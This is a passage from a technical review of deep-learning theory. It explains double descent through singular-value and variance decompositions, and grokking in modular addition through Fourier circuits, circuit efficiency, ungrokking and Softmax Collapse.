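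The location of the peak is less secure than the sum. Li and Sonthalia (2024), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, give two simple examples in which test error peaks while there are still more data points than parameters. They suggest that the peak's position depends on the directions in the data as well as on the singular values. The identity would still hold for plain least squares, but the examples cast doubt on the argument that the harmful direction must appear at N = D.

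The sum also gives little information about how low the error falls past the peak. When parameters outnumbered examples, the error stayed high on the life-expectancy data but was low on the other three datasets, a difference Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to the bias term. Belkin and colleagues suggest that the error can fall so far in the second descent because a larger model contains more functions that fit the data exactly, which improves the chance that one of them is smooth. When they fitted ten points with 40 random features, the scaled size of the coefficients was about 695. With 4,000 features it was about 159, and the fitted curve looked smoother.

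### Why researchers blame different sources of variance

In linear regression, adding a parameter means adding a feature, which changes the data as well as the model. Random-feature models are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, so a researcher can widen them without changing the data. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated these networks' test error exactly in the limit of very large models and datasets, and recovered the whole double descent curve.

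These models bring in a new source of chance. Predictions now depend on the initial weights as well as on the training inputs and the noise in their labels, and researchers wanted to know which of these was responsible for the peak. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that earlier answers depended on the bookkeeping. Consider just the initial weights P and the training data D. The variance of the predictions splits into three parts:

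V = V_P + V_D + V_PD

V_P is the variance due to the weights alone, V_D the variance due to the data alone, and V_PD the variance that appears only when both vary. Suppose these are 1, 2 and 40 (invented figures). A researcher who first subtracts the variance due to the data attributes the remaining 41 to the initial weights. A colleague who first subtracts the variance due to the weights attributes the remaining 42 to the data. Both calculations are correct, but each includes the interaction in the remainder. A third convention counts only the effect of label noise as variance, so a large part of the peak is counted as bias.

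Adlam and Pennington keep the interaction as a separate term. They prove that only one split treats all the sources alike and remains consistent when some of them are averaged out. In random-feature models, the terms that diverge at the threshold are the interaction between weights and training inputs and the three-way interaction that also involves label noise. Label noise therefore makes the peak worse but isn't needed to produce it. This agrees with the linear account, in which residuals can also come from a mismatch between the features and the target. Averaging the predictions of many networks with different initial weights should remove the peak, and so should averaging over many training samples, because an interaction vanishes when any of its sources is averaged out.

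Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, used analysis of variance and a different kind of random first layer, and also found that the interaction between samples and initialisation can outweigh their separate effects. An earlier study had removed the sources in a fixed order and concluded that label noise and initialisation dominate. Lin and Dobriban showed that such decompositions are special cases of their own and that the order matters.

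These results don't contradict the sum over singular directions, which splits the error of one fitted model on one input, while the variance terms split the spread of predictions over many imagined repetitions of the experiment. A decomposition whose terms add up may therefore not be the only one, and a claim that initialisation "causes" the peak means little without knowing how the researcher treated the interaction.

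### From linear models to deep networks

The algebra applies only to a fixed matrix of features. Certain infinitely wide networks meet this condition because they make the same predictions as a linear regression on a particular set of features, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the same intuition extends to them. In an ordinary deep network, training changes the features. One could treat the activations of the last hidden layer as X and apply the formula to the final layer, but this would not explain why training produced those activations, which may already reflect the noisy labels.

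Nakkiran and colleagues called the mechanism in deep networks an important open question. They suggest informally that a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the data, so a few wrong labels distort the whole function, whereas a larger network can fit the wrong labels and still get most inputs right. In support, they found that averaging several networks helps considerably near the threshold, as the variance decompositions suggest it should. The peaks were strongest when they had deliberately mislabelled some training images, although some appeared without added noise. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, studied the learned features and argue that large networks fit mislabelled examples while keeping them separate from the clean ones around them. They too say that deep learning has no accepted theory of the mechanism.

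A more direct way to connect the linear case to networks would be to track the quantity that matters in the linear case. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) shows that the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance, which is a squared singular value up to scaling, controls the excess error of gradient descent in least squares. It conjectures that the same quantity in a network's intermediate layers links model size to the peak, but cautions that this link may not always hold.

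### Peaks over training time

When the error peaks during a single run, the number of parameters stays the same and so does the dataset. Stephenson and Lee explain how this can happen in a linear model by following each direction through training. Gradient descent learns directions with a large eigenvalue λ (those along which the data vary most) before directions with a small one. After t steps at learning rate γ, the share of a direction's slope still to be learned is q = (1 − γλ)ᵗ. Their formula for the expected test error amounts to adding up, over all directions:

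error from one direction = q² + c(1 − q)²

The first part is signal not yet learned, and the second is noise already fitted. The constant c is the size of the noise relative to the signal in that direction. Stephenson and Lee assume that only the quickly learned directions are noisy, so c is zero for the slowly learned ones.

Two directions are enough to produce the curve. In an invented example, q halves at every step in a noisy direction with c = 1, but falls by only 1 per cent per step in a clean direction. The total error starts at 2. It drops to 1.48 after one step, as the model learns the fast signal, and climbs to 1.86 by step 6, as the model fits the noise. It then falls slowly towards 1 as the model learns the clean direction. With c = 0.1 there is no peak, because the slow improvement outweighs the small rise. With c = 3 the error ends at 3, so it would be better to stop after the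 first step, when the error is 1.98.

Real networks show a similar pattern. Stephenson and Lee trained image classifiers of various widths with up to 10 per cent of the labels randomised, ten times for each setting. In the wider networks, a peak appeared once about 2.5 per cent of the labels were random. At higher noise levels, test error no longer fell below its first minimum during the second descent. Removing slowly learned features from the images eliminated the peak but reduced the final accuracy. Changing the training dynamics also eliminated the peak, and accuracy matched or exceeded that of standard training. This second result is hard to explain under the effective-complexity hypothesis, since the network went from underfitting to fitting its data without a peak.

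These interventions are better evidence than a resemblance between curves, but the explanation depends on how the noise is distributed across the directions. The linear model has no such peak if the noise is spread evenly, and nobody has decomposed the error of a real image classifier direction by direction to check. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that the sensitivity of convolutional networks to small changes in their input rose and fell with the test error over training, but this correlation doesn't show what caused the peak.

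### Whether the peak deserves its own explanation

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that explaining such curves for their own sake is a good use of research. They count double descent, along with grokking, among the "edge cases" that surprise researchers but rarely trouble people building working systems. Ordinary precautions such as early stopping should remove the peak, and it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Belkin and colleagues had earlier estimated, by a rule of thumb, that fitting ImageNet's million images and thousand classes might take a billion parameters. Many of the networks then used on ImageNet had fewer, so they would never have reached the threshold where the peak occurs.

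*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that double descent is decades old and that existing theory can account for it. A review, *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning*, holds that the curve matters in practice because it weakens the rule that larger models overfit more. These positions are compatible. A practitioner may never encounter the peak and still choose a larger model because test error falls again beyond it.

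Jeffares and van der Schaar object to narrow hypotheses that fit only one curve, but they think odd phenomena are still worth studying as tests of broader theories. In their account, research on double descent has led to better ways of setting learning rates for different layers and to new thinking about how memorisation affects generalisation. They want researchers to ask whether a new explanation offers insight beyond the case it was built for. The singular-value formula does, at least for linear models. Schaeffer and colleagues used it to construct training sets that left the training error unchanged but raised the test error by one to three orders of magnitude, by pushing the residuals towards the direction with the smallest singular value.

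## The circuit behind delayed generalisation in modular addition

The exact sum for linear regression depends on fixed features. In a deep network, researchers have to look for the terms of such a sum in the trained weights. One of the most complete attempts concerns grokking, or late generalisation, in a small transformer trained on modular addition.

### Generalisation long after memorisation

Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on some of the entries in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol that gave no information about its size or its place in the counting order. In one run, they trained a network on half the division table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out entries barely rose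 until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

The delay depended heavily on how much of the table the network trained on. For an operation that combined permutations of five objects, when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose almost together. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most of the other changes tested. On some operations, the network never generalised in the time allowed. On one cubic polynomial, it only memorised, even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table.

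### The task and the algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. Given the input "a b =", the network must output a + b modulo 113. It is a single-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP block of 512 neurons. It has no layer normalisation, which makes the logits easier to break down. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 steps, with strong weight decay and using all the training pairs at every step. The network soon fitted these pairs perfectly, and its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent after around 10,000 steps.

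The algorithm places the numbers round a circle and adds them as angles. A frequency k determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Going past 113 brings the angle back to where it started, so the wrapping-round in modular addition needs no separate step. The network computes its answer in four stages:

1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for a few values of k.

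2. The attention heads and the MLP block multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

4. The network adds the results for its different frequencies, giving each a weight α:

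   logit for c ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Only the second stage is hard for a network, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The first stage is a lookup, and the last two need only fixed weights. An attention head can perform this kind of multiplication because it multiplies the information it carries by an attention weight, and both can vary with the input. Two of the four heads do this, each at one frequency, while the other two mainly amplify the sines and cosines. The MLP block must therefore compute the products at the remaining frequencies.

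A smaller case shows why the right answer wins. Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 lies at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1. The angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4, the angle of the number 1. With frequencies 1 to 3 and every α equal to 1, the scores are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
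|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The right answer has the highest total because it scores the maximum of 1 at every frequency, while no wrong answer scores well at all three. A single frequency would still rank the right answer first here, but by a much smaller margin. Modulo 113, the margin from a single frequency is even smaller. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

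### How much of the output the formula captures

A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. The researchers fitted only five numbers to about 1.4 million logits, one for every combination of a, b and c. When they replaced the logits with this approximation, test loss fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. Both losses are so small that the improvement makes no practical difference, but it shows that the other 5 per cent of the variance isn't necessary for correct answers.

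A good fit could still describe a pattern that the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. The five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the MLP block's activations, one for each sine and cosine. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits did substantial damage, while removing any other frequency did none.

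The formula comes close to a term-by-term account of the finished network's output. The gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong answer c is approximately:

logit difference ≈ Σ_k α_k [1 − cos(w_k(a + b − c))]

Each of the five frequencies contributes one term to the logits, and Nanda and colleagues could follow the growth of every α_k through training. These terms explain how the logits changed. The loss and accuracy are non-linear functions of the logits, so they cannot be divided among the frequencies in the same way.

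### Three phases of training

Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could look for it at earlier checkpoints, before it visibly affected test accuracy. They defined two progress measures. The first step in both is to rewrite the logits as a sum of waves in a and b, which is possible for any function on a grid.

restricted loss = the loss after removing every wave except those the algorithm uses at the five key frequencies (a constant also stays)

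excluded loss = the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies

Restricted loss measures how well the circuit would do without interference from the rest of the network. Excluded loss measures how well the rest would do on the training pairs without the circuit. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five frequencies should hardly affect them.

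The two measures divide the main run into three phases:

- Memorisation lasts until about step 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together, while test loss and restricted loss stay high. The network is fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies.

- Circuit formation lasts from step 1,400 to step 9,400. Training loss and test loss barely move. Excluded loss rises, so the network is relying less on memorised answers, and restricted loss begins to fall. The sum of the squared weights also falls.

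- Cleanup lasts from step 9,400 to step 14,000. Test loss drops suddenly, and the weights shrink sharply. The embedding and output weights become concentrated on a few frequencies. Excluded loss levels off, while restricted loss continues to fall.

Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase because it depends on the sum of everything that affects the logits. A memorising component has learned the right output for its training pairs, but it can push the logits in any direction on other pairs. The invented figures below show the logit of the right answer minus that of one wrong answer.

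| Contribution to the logit difference (invented) | After memorisation | During circuit formation | After cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit, on any pair | +1 | +4 | +10 |
| Memorisation, on a training pair | +9 | +6 | 0 |
| Memorisation, on an unseen pair | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| Total on the training pair | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Total on the unseen pair | −8 | −2 | +10 |

The circuit's contribution quadruples between the first two columns, but the network still gets the unseen pair wrong and the training pair looks the same. Restricted loss follows the first row and excluded loss follows the second, so both show a change that isn't visible in the totals.

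An experiment on the real network supports this explanation. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies at checkpoints during training, accuracy improved. The network could therefore already generalise better than its test accuracy suggested, and the remains of the memorised solution were lowering that accuracy. However, restricted loss kept falling during the cleanup phase, which shows that the circuit was still improving, so the removal of memorised answers may not account for the whole jump.

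The gradual progress also counts against an earlier suggestion that the network drifts at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. Random drift would not explain why the measures improve steadily for 8,000 steps before the network generalises.

### How well the account holds in other runs

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each used three or four key frequencies, though not the same ones. In every network, removing the key frequencies made performance worse than chance, and removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss. All five networks finished memorising at around step 1,400 but completed the two later phases at different times.

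Networks trained on 30 to 50 per cent of the pairs generalised late, while those trained on 60 per cent or more generalised at once. With 10 or 20 per cent, they had not generalised after 40,000 steps. Without weight decay, test performance never jumped and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Using dropout instead of weight decay could also produce a late jump.

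Weight decay is not always necessary for delayed generalisation, since Power and colleagues' million-step run on division generalised without it. Nanda and colleagues suspect that instabilities in the optimiser can have a similar effect to weight decay in such runs. The circuit alone doesn't explain why training favours the general solution or why it takes so long to reach it, because both depend on the dynamics of training.

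The formula also fits some networks much better than others. It explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 70 per cent of the pairs, but only 64 per cent for one trained on 80 per cent, although both were almost perfectly accurate. It explained 84 to 92 per cent for two-layer transformers and 71 to 74 per cent for networks trained with light dropout. Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network that generalised with weight decay had learned some version of the algorithm, but the formula leaves a large part of the output undescribed in the networks it fits worst.

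Researchers could also define both measures only after working out the finished network's algorithm, which is a usual limitation of progress measures. Nanda and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest value. This gives similar curves without requiring knowledge of which frequencies the network will end up using, though one must still know that it will use frequencies at all. The measures also don't predict when the jump will come. Restricted loss was already falling thousands of steps earlier, and the theory doesn't specify how far it must fall before the jump occurs.

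### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the network can lead it to learn a different algorithm. They call the method of adding angles the clock. The alternative, the pizza, also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one straight line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum by finding the nearest line. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

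The pizza needs absolute values where the clock needs multiplication. MLP neurons can supply absolute values easily, because each neuron passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. At a single frequency, the two algorithms give these logits:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza's scores depend on how far apart the inputs are. Modulo 7, both 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 equal 1. A clock with frequencies 1 to 3 gives the right answer a score of 3 in both cases. A pizza with the same frequencies also gives it 3 for 4 + 4, but only 1.75 for 3 + 5, where the best wrong answer scores 0.22. Inputs on opposite sides of the circle are the worst case, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. On a twelve-hour dial, this is true of 1 and 7 and also of 2 and 8. Networks compensate by using several circles, since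 numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. A pizza network was right 32.8 per cent of the time when reduced to one circle, and 91.4 per cent of the time with three.

Zhong and colleagues identified the two algorithms by training two nearly identical transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other had its attention weights fixed at a constant value, so it could not use them to multiply. In the second network, the right answer's logit depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

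A formula for the wrong algorithm can evidently explain three-quarters of the variance, because the two formulas share a factor. The fits of 64 to 74 per cent that Nanda and colleagues found in their other networks therefore do not establish that those networks added angles. The 95 per cent fit in their main network, together with the evidence from its attention heads, is reasonable support for a clock.

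Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks fell in between, possibly running a clock on some circles and a pizza on others. Many fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of those algorithms unexplained.

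### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention all carry out the same algorithm at a higher level of description, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for instance, 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and 3, 8 and 13 leave remainder 3 when divided by 5. Only 8 is in both sets.

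A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be split into smaller factors in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that the network uses looser sets, called approximate cosets. Each contains numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. In the table for 3 + 5 modulo 7, for example, the numbers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at frequency 1; 1, 4 and 5 at frequency 2; and 1, 3 and 6 at frequency 3. Only the right answer, 1, belongs to all three sets.

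The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies needed to give the correct answer a comfortable lead should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, because each additional frequency eliminates more wrong answers. McCracken and colleagues trained clocks, pizzas and plain networks on moduli of widely different sizes, both prime and composite, and logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies. The exceptions are the simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, in which the number of frequencies is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or a learned embedding reduced the number sharply.

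This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but the mathematics assumes that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, 433 of the 512 neurons came close to this, with one frequency explaining more than 85 per cent of each neuron's variance. Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks are not necessarily counterexamples, because the test for circles examines the largest directions in the embedding, not individual neurons. The history of the subject also gives some reason for caution. As McCracken and colleagues recount, an earlier proposal extended the idea of adding angles to other mathematical groups, including permutations. Other researchers then examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different kind of circuit, although McCracken and colleagues think it is consistent with their own theory.

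The shared description leaves out how a network computes its waves, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ. He, Wang and colleagues fill in some of this detail for two-layer networks without attention in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). They found that each neuron responds to one frequency and gives a noisy signal by itself. Neurons that share a frequency have waves shifted by different amounts, spaced evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel when the output layer adds their signals.

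Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm therefore depends on the purpose of the description. The shared strategy is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will use, but researchers also need the lower-level description to follow a circuit through training. For example, Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss keeps only waves that depend on a + b, so in a pizza network it would discard the part of the circuit's output that depends on a − b.

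## Why the general solution arrives late, and when it is lost again

The Fourier circuit for modular addition does not explain why a network that already fits its training data keeps changing, or why training does not find the general solution first. The best-tested explanation is based on how large the weights must be for the memorised solution and for the general one.

### Two circuits under weight decay

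Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from two opposing pressures on a network's weights. Once the network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by enlarging its logits, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights. Training therefore favours circuits that produce the same logits with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call these circuits more efficient, and measure the size of the weights by the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

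On this account, grokking requires a network to have both a circuit that generalises and one that only memorises. The general circuit must be more efficient but slower to learn. The network therefore memorises first. As the general circuit forms, the network can keep its loss low with smaller weights by relying more on that circuit and less on memorised answers.

To check that these three conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues built a simulation from two fixed lookup tables. The general table gave right answers on all inputs, and the memorised table gave right answers on the training inputs but confident wrong ones elsewhere. Training adjusted only how strongly each table counted. With all three conditions met, test loss fell late. It never fell when the general table needed more norm than the memorised one, and it fell without delay when both tables could grow equally fast. A real network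 has to build its circuits, so the simulation shows only that competition between two existing solutions can produce grokking.

### The critical dataset size

A circuit that performs addition can stay the same when the training set gains another pair, but a memorising circuit has to store the new answer. The memorising circuit should therefore become less efficient as the dataset grows, and at some critical size the two circuits should be equally efficient.

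Let P_G be the norm that the general circuit needs to give the right answer a logit of 1, and P_M the norm that the memorising circuit needs. If the two circuits contribute logits w_G and w_M, Varma and colleagues model the weight-decay penalty as:

penalty = (α/2) × [(w_G^(1/κ) P_G)² + (w_M^(1/κ) P_M)²]

Here α is the strength of weight decay. The exponent comes from the fact that, in a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, although the model allows κ to be any positive number. Both circuits give the same logits on the training pairs, so the training loss depends only on the total, w_G + w_M, and the penalty determines the split. If κ is below 2, the cheapest split is:

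w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ))

The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent 3. Suppose each memorised pair adds 1 to the squared norm, so that P_M = √D for D training pairs, and P_G is always 30. These values of P_M and P_G are invented, as is the fixed total logit of 9 in the table.

| Training pairs | P_M | P_G | Logit from general circuit | Logit from memorising circuit | Right minus wrong answer on an unseen pair |
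|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 15 | 30 | 1 | 8 | −7 |
| 900 | 30 | 30 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 3,600 | 60 | 30 | 8 | 1 | +7 |

The critical size in this example is 900 pairs. The strength α does not appear in the ratio, so stronger weight decay should not change the critical size, though it may change how long training takes. If κ is 2 or more, the penalty is lowest when one circuit supplies the whole logit, and the network switches completely from one circuit to the other at 900 pairs. The theory does not establish whether this case applies to a real network.

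### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues first measured the weight norm that memorising and generalising networks needed to produce a given logit, using one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorised, they trained on random labels. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large datasets and kept those in which the Fourier algorithm accounted for more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits. The norm rose with dataset size in the memorising networks but not in the generalising ones. In both, it also varied considerably with the random starting weights.

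The theory also predicts that a network that has already generalised will lose this ability if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size, because memorising then becomes the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table of 12,769 pairs, then on subsets of seven sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten networks for each size. Training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent throughout, but test accuracy collapsed on the smaller subsets. With 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks settled at around 70 per cent test accuracy.

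Neural networks often forget old tasks when they train on new ones, but here the researchers had only removed examples. The theory also predicted that final accuracy would change sharply around one dataset size and that the strength of weight decay would not affect it, neither of which ordinary forgetting would suggest. Both predictions held for modular addition. In nine other tasks, the accuracy of many networks also fell on small subsets, often almost to zero, and in most cases the transition did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

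Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and generalise only partly, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs. At least six clearly ended in this state, including one with a test accuracy of 83 per cent. Others passed through it. One network with 1,532 pairs reached about 55 per cent after 8 million passes through its data, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100 per cent. The researchers suspect it had found a more efficient version of the general circuit, because its parameter norm dropped at the same time.

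In the same experiments, a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70 per cent, more than twice as many as in the ungrokking runs. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds. Some of the gap may reflect unfinished training, since they expect that many of the partly generalising networks would have generalised fully with more time.

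### Why the general solution is slow

The efficiency account assumes that the general circuit is slow to learn, but Varma and colleagues leave open why. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) offers a partial answer for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps between them. It compares the time taken to fit the labels with the time weight decay takes to simplify the network's overall map from inputs to outputs.

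If the right answers' lead over the wrong ones keeps growing at a steady rate, the time to reach a loss of ε grows only with log(1/ε), so reducing the target loss a hundredfold adds a fixed number of steps. The time to simplify the map grows as a power of the precision required, so demanding a hundred times more precision multiplies that time by a fixed factor. Tan and colleagues prove both results under stated assumptions about late training. The argument extends to a ReLU network (one whose neurons replace negative inputs with zero) only while the same neurons stay active on each training example, and they do not prove that training reaches a period when this holds.

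Other theories also attribute the delay to weight decay working slowly on a network that already fits its data. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, by Boursier and colleagues (2025), the training loss dominates at first and the network behaves almost as if it had no weight decay. Once the loss is near zero, many settings of the weights fit equally well, and weight decay gradually moves the network towards those with a smaller norm.

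### Late generalisation without weight decay

Networks can also generalise late without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' million-step run. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, with weight decay adding to the effect.

Kumar and colleagues (2024) attribute the delay to a change in how the network learns. According to Leon's review, their network first fits the training data using features that have barely moved from their random starting values, which is known as lazy learning. It generalises only once training has changed the features enough to suit the task. If the initial features already suit the task, there is no delay. The delay also requires a dataset large enough to teach useful features but small enough for the network to fit without them. Kumar and colleagues produced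 late generalisation with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, so a shrinking weight norm cannot be necessary in general.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, attribute the reason weight decay so often seems essential in practice to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. After a network has fitted its training data, much of each update only scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Eventually the right answer leads by so much that the wrong answers are rounded away when the exponentials are summed for the softmax. At a lead of 17, for example, the wrong answers together contribute e^−17, or about 0.00000004, for every 1 from the right answer. In standard 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to exactly 1. The loss becomes zero, and so does the part of the gradient that would raise the right answer's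 logit. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

Prieto and colleagues trained small networks without weight decay and found that generalisation stopped when the collapse began, and that the collapse began later with 64-bit numbers. They then replaced the exponentials in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. With the ordinary softmax, networks trained on 40 per cent of the pairs modulo 113 had stayed at chance test accuracy. With the replacement, they generalised late, and their weight norm rose substantially as they did so. In another experiment, the researchers removed the part of each update that only scales up the logits, and the networks generalised quickly with no initial period of overfitting. This result is better evidence about the delay itself than the softmax result, which mainly explains why some networks never generalise.

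Replacing the exponentials changes the loss function as well as the rounding. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) separates these effects by keeping the ordinary loss and rewriting the calculation to give the correct gradient. Without weight decay, a network learning a² + b² modulo 97 reached 61 per cent test accuracy with the standard calculation, then hit the rounding limit and dropped to 23 per cent. With the corrected calculation, it continued to 85 per cent.

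The drop happens because the Adam optimiser divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This average shrinks while the gradients are rounded to zero, so the first nonzero gradient produces a very large step. Weight decay does not always prevent this. Barron and colleagues show that, with Adam's default setting, weight decay stops the lead from growing at about 18.4, just above the limit of 16.6 for 32-bit numbers. In their runs on addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the correction raised average test accuracy from 94 to 100 per cent and made all five networks generalise sooner. The networks still grokked, so rounding errors can lengthen the delay but are not its only cause.

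Rounding errors do not always delay generalisation. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) describes networks trained on addition modulo 59 with their weight norm held constant. At a norm of 62, there was no collapse, and the 32-bit and 64-bit runs both generalised after 12,000 to 13,000 steps. At 68, the 32-bit runs suffered collapse but generalised after about 25,000 steps, while the 64-bit runs had not generalised by step 60,000.

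### Is it a phase transition?

Physicists distinguish gradual changes from first-order transitions, such as freezing, in which two states can coexist and a barrier can keep a system in its old state. Rubin and colleagues (2024) analysed two-layer networks trained with added noise until they reached equilibrium. Some hidden neurons switched abruptly from a state unrelated to the task to one specialised for it. In modular addition, the specialised neurons represented Fourier waves. Rubin and colleagues interpret this switch as a first-order transition.

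Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion after estimating how much of the space of possible weights corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They found no barrier between memorising and generalising, which they consider incompatible with a strict first-order transition. Their optimiser removed most of the delay in generalising without constraining the weight norm.

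The gap between the dataset sizes for semi-grokking and ungrokking is weak evidence that a barrier keeps the network in its current state after another becomes favoured, because slow training could produce the same gap. Ungrokking gives stronger support to the efficiency account, which predicted it before it was observed. A theory of how features first move away from their starting values does not, by itself, explain why a network gives up useful features when it loses some of its data. The experiments without weight decay show that the efficiency account cannot cover every case, but they do not contradict it where weight decay is present.

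### Why training finds Fourier waves

These theories could all apply to many tasks, but none explains why the general solution to modular addition is made of waves. Two papers from 2026 study how the waves arise in two-layer networks without attention.

He and colleagues found that each neuron begins with a random mixture of frequencies, which compete until one dominates. The winner tends to have a large initial amplitude and a good alignment between the neuron's input and output waves. Take a neuron that adds cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ) and squares the result. Part of its output is:

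2 cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b))

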